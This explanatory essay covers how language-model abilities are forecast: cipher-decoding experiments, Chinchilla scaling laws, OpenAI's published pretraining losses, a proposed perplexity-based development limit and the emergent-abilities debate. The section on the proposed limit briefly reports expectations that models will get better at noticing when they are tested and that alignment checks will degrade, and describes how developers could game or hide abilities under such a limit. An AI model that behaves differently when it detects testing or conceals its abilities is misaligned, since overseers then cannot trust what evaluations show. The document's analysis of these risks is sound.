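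*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, the journal version of the work (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), includes an error by GPT-4 that shows the effect. A coded sentence said that people's names "were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 decoded it as "were changed for security reasons". With a shift of 13, "chanted" becomes "punagrq" and "changed" becomes "punatrq", which differ in one letter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model's grasp of the cipher gives the observed letters a probability of 0.9 if the word was "chanted" and 0.05 if it was "changed", and that "changed" is 50 times as likely in that sentence. Multiplying these figures gives a ratio of 0.9 to 2.5, so "changed" has a probability of about 74 per cent. If the 0.05 were 0.01, "chanted" would have a probability of about 64 per cent. A slightly better grasp of the cipher is enough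 to reverse the result, so models should make more of these errors on rare ciphers, which they have practised less.

### What GPT-4 got right and wrong

To vary the probability of the answer, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from an online news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made less likely versions by having another model substitute words that fitted the grammar but not the context ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"). They then shuffled the words of these versions to make very unlikely ones. Every prompt named the shift and included a worked example. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the likely sentences and 13 per cent of the shuffled ones.

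They also tested GPT-4 on the likely sentences with every shift from 1 to 25. The most common shifts in a large public collection of web text are 1, 3 (which Julius Caesar used) and 13. GPT-4 scored at least 50 per cent on those three and below 3 per cent on the others. Because 13 is half the length of the alphabet, a model that counts in the wrong direction still gets the right letter with that shift. But that advantage can't explain why GPT-4 scored 82 per cent with a shift of 1, 76 per cent with a shift of 3 and only 2 per cent with a shift of 2.

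The prediction was less accurate in its details. Of the three shifts, 13 is by far the most common, yet GPT-4 did better with 1 and 3. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training text may have differed from the public collection they searched, perhaps with fewer forum posts and more explanations of ciphers. They may be right, but nobody outside OpenAI could check this.

The same contrast between common and rare versions appeared in other tasks. These are GPT-4's accuracies in per cent, from the 2023 experiments:

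| Common version | Accuracy | Rarer version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76 | Join their second letters | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33 | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0 |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80 | Sort them in reverse | 32 |
| Put a sentence into Pig Latin | 39 | Use an invented variant with a different ending | 13 |

Sorting gives the most convincing evidence, because the researchers included a comparison in which they expected no gap in accuracy. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. When GPT-4 sorted numbers instead of words, it scored 82 per cent for ascending order and 80 per cent for descending order, so sorting in reverse isn't hard in itself.

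In the journal version, McCoy and colleagues repeated the work with Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 as well as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The probability of the output affected accuracy in nearly every case. When GPT-4 had to swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it, its score went from 2 per cent on unlikely sentences to 83 per cent on likely ones. The probability of the input usually mattered little, as the researchers had predicted. The clear exception was giving the birthdays of public figures, which a model can't work out from the name and must have learned in training.

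The models' errors also fitted the Bayesian account. Asked to decode a sentence about a professor, encoded with a shift of 10, GPT-4 returned Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. Under this account, a model that gets almost no information from the coded letters should produce text that is likely regardless of the input, such as a famous quotation.

McCoy and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected models to make mistakes, so the scores are not a general measure of GPT-4's ability. This selection matters less when comparing two versions of a task. Wu and colleagues, whom they cite, found a similar pattern on different tasks, such as working out what Python code would do if the language numbered items from one instead of zero.

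### Reasoning models and later tests

GPT-4 answered most of these questions straight away. When the researchers had it write out its steps first, its accuracy rose, but the effects of probability remained. In 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it trained with reinforcement learning to reason through problems before answering. If the errors came from next-token prediction, a different kind of training might have removed them.

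Optimizing a model for reasoning removed some of these weaknesses. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1 did about equally well on the common and rare versions of the original tasks. Because perfect or near-perfect scores can hide a difference, they made two tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse. It was also better at decoding shift ciphers with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12, but only when the decoded sentences were less likely.

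The effect of output probability was easier to see. On the shift cipher, o1's accuracy rose from 47 per cent for the least likely sentences to 92 per cent for the most likely. It also tended to use more hidden reasoning tokens on unlikely answers. For acronyms, o1 scored 100 per cent with first letters and 99.9 per cent with second letters, but it used far more tokens on the second letters. Accuracy alone would not show this difference, which affects cost and delay. Three of the five pairs of tasks, however, showed almost no difference in token use.

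Later studies have covered parts of this comparison. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested models released in 2024 and early 2025 on decoding single words across all 25 shifts, with a plain instruction to reason step by step. Llama 3.1 405B got 44.2 per cent right, GPT-4o 79.5 per cent and o3-mini, a reasoning model that succeeded o1, 98.4 per cent at its highest reasoning setting. So a rare shift is no longer much of an obstacle to a reasoning model when the answer is a common word. The test used only common words, so it did not measure the effect of output probability. A different prompt cut o3-mini's score from 98.4 to 24.6 per cent. The researchers attribute the drop largely to wrongly formatted answers, an error that would be hard to predict from the training objective.

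Some of GPT-4o's answers in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) suggest why reasoning helps. The model correctly decoded a message with a shift of 6 after writing out what each letter stood for, but got an encoding wrong when it answered immediately. In another case it described the right method but still gave a wrong answer, so writing out the steps doesn't prevent every error.

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, tested for the underlying preference directly. They gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters and measured the probability each model assigned to each possible shift. Random letters carry no information about the shift, so an unbiased model would assign about 3.8 per cent to each of the 26 options, including no shift. All three models clearly favoured some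 shifts over others, but their preferences differed. This supports the idea that models have existing biases that affect how they handle a cipher. The differences also count against inferring those biases from the objective, since all three models had learned to predict the next token.

The evidence for a persistent effect is therefore strongest for o1, an older model. None of the later studies compares likely and unlikely answers on the strongest models of 2026. Models that can run code can avoid the problem, because a few lines of Python decode every shift equally well. McCoy and colleagues saw this in a version of GPT-4 that could run programs, though they checked only informally.

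### A prediction about errors

The method predicted which of two similar problems would be harder for a model, but not whether the model could solve either. The same reasoning applied to GPT-4, which decoded half of the likely sentences, and to Gemini 1.0, which decoded none. McCoy and colleagues call it remarkable that GPT-4, a system trained to predict words, can decode such a cipher at all. Someone using their method before training could have said that shift 13 would probably be easier than shift 12, but could not have predicted that the model would be able to decode ciphers.

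Even the successful predictions relied on more than the objective, because the researchers had to count examples in web text to know which version of a task was common. They also say that any system that models text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, and that any system that learns from statistics would probably be sensitive to the frequency of tasks. If so, they could have made much the same predictions for a model trained on the same text with a different objective.

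A validator can still use this kind of prediction to choose test cases. When GPT-4 was asked to count the letters in two strings, one with 30 letters and one with 29, it answered 30 both times. The number 30 is much more common in text than 29. By the same reasoning, a model that summarises loan agreements should be more likely to change a 29-day notice period to 30 days than the reverse. A bank could test this by replacing one ordinary detail with an unusual one in each of a few hundred agreements and counting how often the summary changes it back.

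## The view that the measured loss, not the formula, forecasts capability

People who hold the third view compare models such as GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 by how well each has learned to predict, rather than by the formula used to train them. Loss on held-out text falls along smooth curves as developers enlarge a model and give it more text, and models with a lower loss are usually more capable. If both relationships are reliable, a developer can forecast a model's loss before training it, and a reviewer can use the loss to judge what the model can probably do. The relationship between scale and loss is well established, but the one between loss and capability is strong only under conditions that rarely apply when a buyer compares products.

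### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that gives the loss as a function of model size, amount of data or amount of computation. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that the loss falls as a power law in each of these, meaning that every tenfold increase shrinks the loss by the same factor. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

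The best-known version comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). These researchers at DeepMind trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted this formula to the losses:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$, the perfect predictor's loss, is what would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The second term is the cost of having a finite model, and the third is the cost of having finite data. The published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, they give

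$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7\times 10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4\times 10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

Ten times as many parameters would cut the second term by a little over half, lowering the loss by about 0.045. Ten times as much text would lower it by about 0.078. No amount of either would bring the loss below 1.69.

DeepMind built a model of this size, called Chinchilla, to test the formula's main practical lesson, that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Its earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, using about the same amount of computation. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, which is higher than its prediction for Chinchilla. Although Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size, it scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test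 covering 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60 per cent.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, re-estimated the formula's constants from many of the original data points, which they recovered from a graph in the original paper. The published formula fitted these points badly, and its confidence intervals were implausibly narrow. Intervals that narrow would have required over 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. The new fit changes the same model's predicted loss only slightly, from 1.94 to 1.97. But it raises $E$ to 1.82, so the part of the loss that further scaling could remove falls from 0.25 to 0.16. A forecast of the next model's loss can therefore be quite accurate even when nobody knows how much further scaling could reduce it.

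No term in the formula refers to a task. $N$ and $D$ are quantities, and the content of the training text affects the result only through the fitted constants. A developer who fitted one curve to models trained on Python and another to models trained on French novels would get different constants, but could not tell from them which models could program. OpenAI later used a curve of this kind to forecast GPT-4's final loss from much smaller training runs. Predicting an ability from such a forecast requires separate evidence that loss and ability are correlated.

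### Evidence that loss tracks ability

If loss determines ability, a large model partway through training should be about as capable as a smaller one that reached the same loss later. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues tested this in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022), using saved copies of Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, from different points in training. Perplexity strongly predicted how well a model did on 74 multiple-choice tasks with examples in the prompt, whatever the model's size. At a given perplexity, models of different sizes were also improving most on much the same tokens.

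*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compares test scores with loss across more than 30 models, all trained from scratch on the same English and Chinese text with the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and architecture. When scores were plotted against loss, the points for the three main models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, fell on nearly the same curve. On some tests, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, every model did no better than chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores began to rise. Du and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced right-or-wrong scoring with measures that give partial credit. This result is relevant to a separate dispute about whether such thresholds come from the choice of metric.

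This is good evidence that loss is a better guide than size. A reader who knew only that a model had 6 billion parameters could not tell which side of the threshold it was on, because that depended on how long it had trained. But Du and colleagues found the threshold by testing models on both sides of it. If all their models had stopped at a loss of 2.3, they would have seen only chance performance, with no sign that the threshold was 2.2.

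The OPT models also shared their training text, as did Du's, and later work shows how much depends on that. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues, in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (first circulated in late 2024), studied how a model's loss on one body of text relates to its loss on another. They found that a simple curve describes the relation:

$$L_1 \approx K\,(L_0 - E_0)^{\kappa} + E_1$$

$L_0$ and $L_1$ are the two losses, $E_0$ and $E_1$ are the floors they can't fall below, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. As the part of one loss above its floor shrinks, the corresponding part of the other shrinks at a steady proportional rate. The curves gave good predictions for training runs with 20 times as much computation as any used to fit them.

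*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that what moves a model from one such curve to another is mainly its pretraining data. Model size and training settings had little effect, and so did replacing the usual transformer network with Mamba, which has a quite different design. Models trained on the same text stayed close to one curve. Two models with the same loss on one test set could have different losses on another if they were trained on different text.

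This result is useful to developers because small, cheap models can help them predict the abilities of larger ones trained on the same text. It is much less useful to a bank choosing between two vendors, whose models presumably learned from different data. Even within one company, the mix of text changes between model generations, so a loss that predicted ability well for last year's models may not do so for this year's.

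### OpenAI's published losses

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for the third view in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay that gives the losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. Developers usually treat such figures as trade secrets. As Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains, the losses measure how well each model predicts a fixed, held-out snapshot of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki calls the loss log-perplexity.

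Pachocki describes a base model as a compressor, because text it predicts well takes fewer bits to store. A program can encode a token in about $-\log_2 p$ bits if the model gave it probability $p$. At a loss of 0.99 nats per token, code takes about 1.43 bits per token, and at 0.76 about 1.10. On his account, pretraining a better compressor creates abilities that nobody designed, which prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then draw out.

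The table lists his figures beside the abilities he reports. The middle column shows $e^{-L}$ for each loss $L$, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens. A model that gave every correct token that probability would have the same loss.

| Loss on OpenAI's code | Geometric-mean probability of the correct token | What Pachocki reports |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation, as in the original ChatGPT |
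| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: productive use of chain of thought, reasoning written out before the answer |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |

A chatbot of 2022 differs by ten percentage points from a model that, by Pachocki's account, resolved questions he and his colleagues had long thought about. OpenAI had been testing its models on open mathematics problems for more than a year. After it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, he writes, solutions began arriving one after another in a single Slack thread.

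The differences are larger than they look, partly because they compound. Over a passage of 100 tokens, a drop in loss from 0.99 to 0.76 makes the correct passage about 10 billion times as probable. An average over code also includes many tokens that any decent model gets right, such as closing brackets. If both models predict four tokens in five with near certainty, essentially all the loss comes from the remaining fifth. The geometric-mean probability on those harder tokens would then rise from about 0.7 to 2.2 per cent, a threefold improvement. Even so, nobody could tell from these numbers that the step from 37 to 40 per cent brought useful reasoning and the step from 45 to 47 brought new mathematics.

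Pachocki agrees, and stresses that it wasn't clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these losses. Extrapolating from recent progress, he expects more "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, where the geometric-mean probability would be about 50 per cent. He says he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

This predicts that something will happen, but not what. Such forecasts can still be useful. For decades, engineers used the steady growth in transistors per chip to predict that computers would become much cheaper and more powerful, though they couldn't predict smartphones from that trend. A regulator could use such a forecast to decide when to look more closely, but a validator who has to approve a model for reading loan agreements needs to know how well it reads them.

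Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued that predicting text could demand more than human ability, responded to the graph by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where on its vertical axis. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes the remark and adds that loss and mathematical ability improved over the same years as nearly everything else about these systems, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the lower loss. The effect of loss is hard to separate from the effects of other changes in one company's successive models. Xia and Du could compare models of different sizes at the same loss, but the public has no such comparison for OpenAI's models.

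### What the numbers can be compared with

Jurafsky and Martin's warning about comparing models that split text differently applies to these figures. Suppose two models give a 100-character piece of code exactly the same probability, $e^{-20}$. The first model's tokenizer splits the code into 20 tokens and the second's splits it into 25. The first model's loss per token is 1.0 and the second's is 0.8, though they are equally good at predicting the code. This difference is nearly as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and the model that solved open problems.

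In the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that this affects the comparison that matters most to OpenAI. Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word, so loss per token would make Anthropic's models look better than they are. The usual remedy is to divide the total loss by a unit that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as bytes. In the example, both models need about 29 bits for 100 characters, or 0.29 bits per byte if each character takes one byte.

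Microsoft avoided the problem because OpenAI let it use a test set of OpenAI's code and the two companies' models share a tokenizer, which makes their losses directly comparable. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced that MAI-2 Base had a loss of 0.819 on that test set. As thezvi reports, he placed the model in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's 2026 models. He also said that other companies would probably have to report bits per byte, and that the industry would need different test sets, since Microsoft's access to this one was a special case.

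Microsoft and OpenAI may still have trained on different data, even though their models were scored on the same test set. If Microsoft trained on more code, MAI-2 Base could match GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and be weaker on legal or medical text. Giving both base models the same post-training and comparing their abilities across many subjects would test the third view. Until somebody does that, 0.819 shows only that Microsoft's model predicts OpenAI's code about as well as Sol's base model does.

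Using code also limits what the figures show about OpenAI's own history. In a footnote to OpenAI's essay, Pachocki concedes that code is a poor proxy for the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on. He chose code because the company relies on those figures most. A bank interested in customer complaints might reasonably ask for losses on ordinary prose instead.

thezvi notes, too, that OpenAI admits the held-out set is small. This is probably a minor problem for ranking the models, because they all face the same files, and a file that happens to be hard is likely to be hard for all of them. It is more serious as a question of coverage. A few unusual projects in a small sample could make up much of the average, and a model that had learned their conventions would gain more than its general ability deserved.

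### The flat stretch and the sudden fall

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. They left the newest point, an unreleased internal model, out of the fit.

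The slow period is a problem for using loss as a general measure of ability. thezvi observes that there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Yet OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time. For example, o1 could decode rare ciphers that GPT-4 could not. thezvi attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 to post-training and the move to reasoning models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5.

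Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity even though it greatly increases what the model can do. But he also holds that GPT-4 could already reason productively in this way, and that this observation led OpenAI to train for it. On this account, the ability was latent in the base model and later training drew it out. That may well be right about reasoning, but the same answer could be given for any ability that appears without a fall in loss. To use the claim, a reviewer would need a way to find out what is latent in a base model before anyone has drawn it out, and the loss doesn't provide one.

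Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about trends in AI, suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for that. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5 per cent fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. Such a change, if uncorrected, would hide real progress and make the curve look too flat. It could not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

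A change in training data could also bend the curve. If OpenAI had trained its 2026 models on a much larger share of code, they would predict its codebase better without necessarily improving as much at anything else. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI made such a change.

Most commentators accept that the fall is real but disagree about its cause. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes it as evidence from inside a closed laboratory that pretraining is still producing better models. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong post, notes that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw suggests that the company may simply have fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements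 and put its idle computing capacity to work, which would involve no lasting change of pace. gw isn't certain of this, but thinks other explanations should have to improve on it. Pachocki's own account is compatible with gw's, since he attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only in smaller part to AI systems helping with the work.

The disagreement greatly affects when the loss might reach the range where Pachocki expects new abilities. Starting from 0.76, a model family would reach 0.70 in about five months at the recent rate of improvement, but in two years and nine months at the earlier rate. The scaling formula doesn't show which rate is more likely, because it describes what happens when a developer adds parameters and data to a fixed method, and better methods change the formula's constants.

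The floor for this text is also unknown, which Pachocki lists among the metric's weaknesses. As the loss approaches the floor, he expects each further reduction to be smaller but to correspond to a larger gain in intelligence. A drop from 0.80 to 0.76 would remove a fifth of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.6, but only a fifteenth if it were 0.2. The dispute over Chinchilla's constants shows that such estimates can be uncertain even when researchers have hundreds of training runs to fit, and the public has only 13 models from OpenAI.

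### Equal loss with unequal ability

Some experiments have deliberately held the loss fixed to test whether ability still varies. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), Liu, Xie and colleagues trained models on simplified, artificial languages for which they could get the loss down to its minimum. Keeping the loss the same, they then separately varied how long training continued after the loss stopped falling, the size of the model, and the training algorithm. The models performed differently on later tasks, and both longer training and larger size helped.

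The researchers traced the difference to the kind of solution that training had found. Solutions with the same loss can differ in flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. Models with flatter solutions did better on the later tasks. Gradient descent tends to move towards flatter solutions even when it can't reduce the loss further, which is why additional training helped.

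Liu's models filled in masked words in the middle of a text, as Google's BERT does, rather than predicting the next token. They had also reached the lowest possible loss, which no large language model has done on real text. So the result doesn't contradict Du's finding that models with equal loss performed alike. Du's models were still well above the lowest possible loss, and in that range reducing the loss and learning something more general may usually go together. Liu and colleagues do show that the link between equal loss and equal performance is a regularity of ordinary training, not a mathematical necessity, so someone who changes the training algorithm has a reason to check whether it still holds.

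There is also a simpler way for loss and accuracy to come apart. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, the 2026 paper with the proof about copied digits, also shows that choosing the model with the lower perplexity can mean choosing the less accurate one. A made-up case with 100 yes-or-no questions shows how:

| | Correct answers | Probability given to the chosen answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
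| Model A | 90 | 0.6 | 0.551 |
| Model B | 80 | 0.8 | 0.500 |

Model A gets more questions right but gives its answers too little probability. Its loss on each correct answer is $-\ln 0.6$, or 0.511, while Model B's is only 0.223. Model B has a higher loss on each mistake, but it makes too few mistakes to cancel out this advantage. If Model A gave its chosen answers a probability of 0.9, which would match its accuracy, its loss would fall to 0.325 without any of its answers changing. Part of any difference in loss may therefore reflect how closely a model's probabilities match its accuracy, which is valuable when estimating risks but is different from how often it is right.

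### A limit on development tied to the loss

Pachocki wants developers to use the measure to set limits as well as describe progress. They would agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and commit not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One milestone he suggests is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects current methods of checking alignment to degrade further as the loss falls, and models to get better at noticing when someone is testing them. He also wants developers to have agreed, by the time anyone first uses such models, on how to evaluate them and how to challenge the arguments for their safety.

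Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, stresses that the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation and that the essay announces no agreement between companies. The range is not the proposed limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date.

For this purpose, the measure has advantages over test scores. Developers can track it across generations of models, whereas OpenAI says the benchmarks of GPT-3's day were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4. It also captures improvements in method that a cap on computing power would miss. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, made that argument in a comment that thezvi quotes, but was unsure whether perplexity is the right metric.

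But a limit gives companies a reason to make their loss look worse, which is easy to do. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss on any text containing a Z would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to something that occurs, but it could still be extremely capable. A less obvious trick would be to reserve a tenth of the probability at every step and spread it evenly over the whole vocabulary. Every correct token would then have about nine-tenths of its former probability, and a loss of 0.76 would rise to about 0.87, but the model's ranking of possible next tokens would not change.

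Larsen and colleagues think that competent auditors could catch crude manipulation by reading the training code and data, and by training the model further to recover abilities its developer had hidden. They are less sure about changes that may or may not count as manipulation, such as switching from next-token prediction to another objective or making an odd change of tokenizer. In reply to a commenter who considered perplexity very easy to game, Davidmanheim thought it was harder to game than most alternatives unless a company was deliberately sabotaging its score on a known test set.

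The other objections would remain even if every company reported honestly. A limit on pretraining loss would not restrict post-training, and Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Companies could also keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. If the limit were then lifted or broken, or a rival stole the methods, capabilities could rise very quickly to the level they would have reached without the limit. Larsen and colleagues still judge that the proposal would do more good than harm, because it would delay the most capable models and give the industry a first standard that it could later amend. They would support it more strongly if it also restricted the build-up of unused methods. Their approval depends on a reasonable third party deciding whether a company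 has complied, and Pachocki does not name one in the essay.

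## Whether abilities appear suddenly or only seem to

The losses OpenAI published mostly fell by a few hundredths at a time, yet Pachocki links particular values to abilities that earlier models lacked. Since 2022 researchers have argued about whether such abilities arrive suddenly or whether the way people score tests makes gradual progress look sudden. The answer matters to a validator, who can get some warning of what next year's model will do by testing this year's if abilities grow gradually. If they appear all at once, a model that completely fails a dangerous task may be followed by one that does it well.

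### The claim

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They added that nobody could have predicted such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph of test scores against scale, the scores stay near the level of random guessing up to some threshold and then rise well above that level. The researchers mostly measured scale by training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

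Some of their examples are tasks a model does from a prompt, such as arithmetic, unscrambling words or answering questions in Persian. Others are techniques that help only large models. Asking a model to write out its reasoning beat ordinary prompting only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. Training on instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and began to help at around 100 billion. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the full count as 137 abilities.

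One of the arithmetic tests combined three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about $2\times10^{22}$ operations. Google's LaMDA models scored close to zero until they reached 68 billion parameters and $10^{23}$ operations, about five times as much computation. So the threshold depends on the model family as well as the task.

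The other example, a test called Word in Context, bears directly on the training objective. Models must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance with one example in the prompt, and Brown and colleagues suggested that the next-token objective, or the architecture that goes with it, might be the cause. Chinchilla failed too. Then Google trained PaLM, a model of the same general kind with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's computation, and it scored above chance. Experts had wrongly inferred a limit from the objective. The objective still matters, though. Wei and colleagues also mention that a short period of further pretraining on a different objective, restoring damaged text, brought out several abilities they had classed as emergent.

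The PaLM family had only three sizes, of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. An improvement between the last two could be sudden or steep but gradual, and there is no model in between to test. Wei and colleagues also sorted the more than 200 tasks in BIG-Bench, a public collection, by type, and found no clear trend that would help predict where jumps occur. Arithmetic, the source of some of the earliest examples, had a relatively low share of emergent tasks.

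### How all-or-nothing scoring makes a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps come from the scoring. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long and that the model gets each token right with probability $p$. If a test gives credit only when the whole answer is correct, and if errors on different tokens are independent, then

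$$\text{exact-match accuracy} = p^{10}$$

The probabilities in the table are invented, but the loss per token roughly halves from each row to the next. Under a power law, this would happen if scale increased by the same factor each time.

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Average wrong tokens out of ten | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.916 | 6.0 | 0.01% |
| 0.64 | 0.446 | 3.6 | 1.2% |
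| 0.80 | 0.223 | 2.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 1.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.5 | 60% |

The third column shows steady improvement from the start, but someone who saw only the last column would report that the two smallest models couldn't do the task and that the ability then rose sharply. A small test makes the illusion worse because the smallest model would almost certainly score zero on 100 questions. It would take tens of thousands of questions to measure its accuracy at all.

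Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false. A model that got every token right in 80 per cent of its answers and every token wrong in the rest would also have a $p$ of 0.80, but its exact-match accuracy would be 80 per cent instead of 11. The chance of an error can also change with the length of the problem, as it seems to have done when GPT-3 added numbers. The formula shows how a jump can arise without any sudden change in the model, but it doesn't accurately describe how language models make mistakes.

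Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump even when the answer is a single token. If a model raises the probability of the right option from 0.49 to 0.51 on a two-option question, its score on that question goes from zero to one. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between the right option's probability and one, falls only from 0.260 to 0.240.

### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues gave four GPT-3 models two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions. On longer answers, exact-match accuracy jumped as model size increased. When they instead scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, they also found that even the smallest models did better than chance.

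For other model families, the researchers had to rely on published results. They checked how each task was scored for the BIG-Bench abilities that Wei had labelled as emergent by hand. Over 92 per cent appeared under just two metrics: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit if the right option is the most probable. Only four of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any emergent abilities. This fits the researchers' explanation, but if most tasks used those two metrics, most real jumps would appear under them too. The researchers could run a more direct test on LaMDA's saved outputs, where the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they switched to the Brier score.

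They also searched the benchmark automatically, using a score that divides the total change in performance by the median change between neighbouring model sizes. The score can differ greatly between model families that both improve sharply at the last step, because it depends on how small the earlier steps are. A family with accuracies of 4, 4.1, 4.2 and 85 per cent would score 810, while one with 4, 8, 15 and 85 per cent would score about 12.

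Some of their evidence comes from image models, where they knew of no reports of sudden abilities. They trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Then they counted a photograph as rebuilt only if its error was below a cutoff they had chosen, and the larger networks appeared to acquire the ability all at once. They did something similar with networks that recognise handwritten characters, giving credit only if a network got every image in a set right. These experiments show that a metric can make gradual improvement look sudden, but not that this explains any particular jump in a language model.

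### What the smoother curve leaves open

In an account by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer says that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper states more cautiously that language models may well have emergent abilities, but that some of those already claimed appear to be mirages.

People often have good reason to choose the all-or-nothing metric. A payment instruction with nine correct digits out of ten sends the money to the wrong account. An attacker gets little from a break-in program that fails because of two wrong lines. In the table, the model with 95 per cent token accuracy is useful in a way that the model with 64 per cent isn't, however smoothly accuracy rises between them. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the dispute is also about what a metric means for mastery of a task. The share of correct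 tokens shows how the model improved, but for many uses a validator has to test the whole answer.

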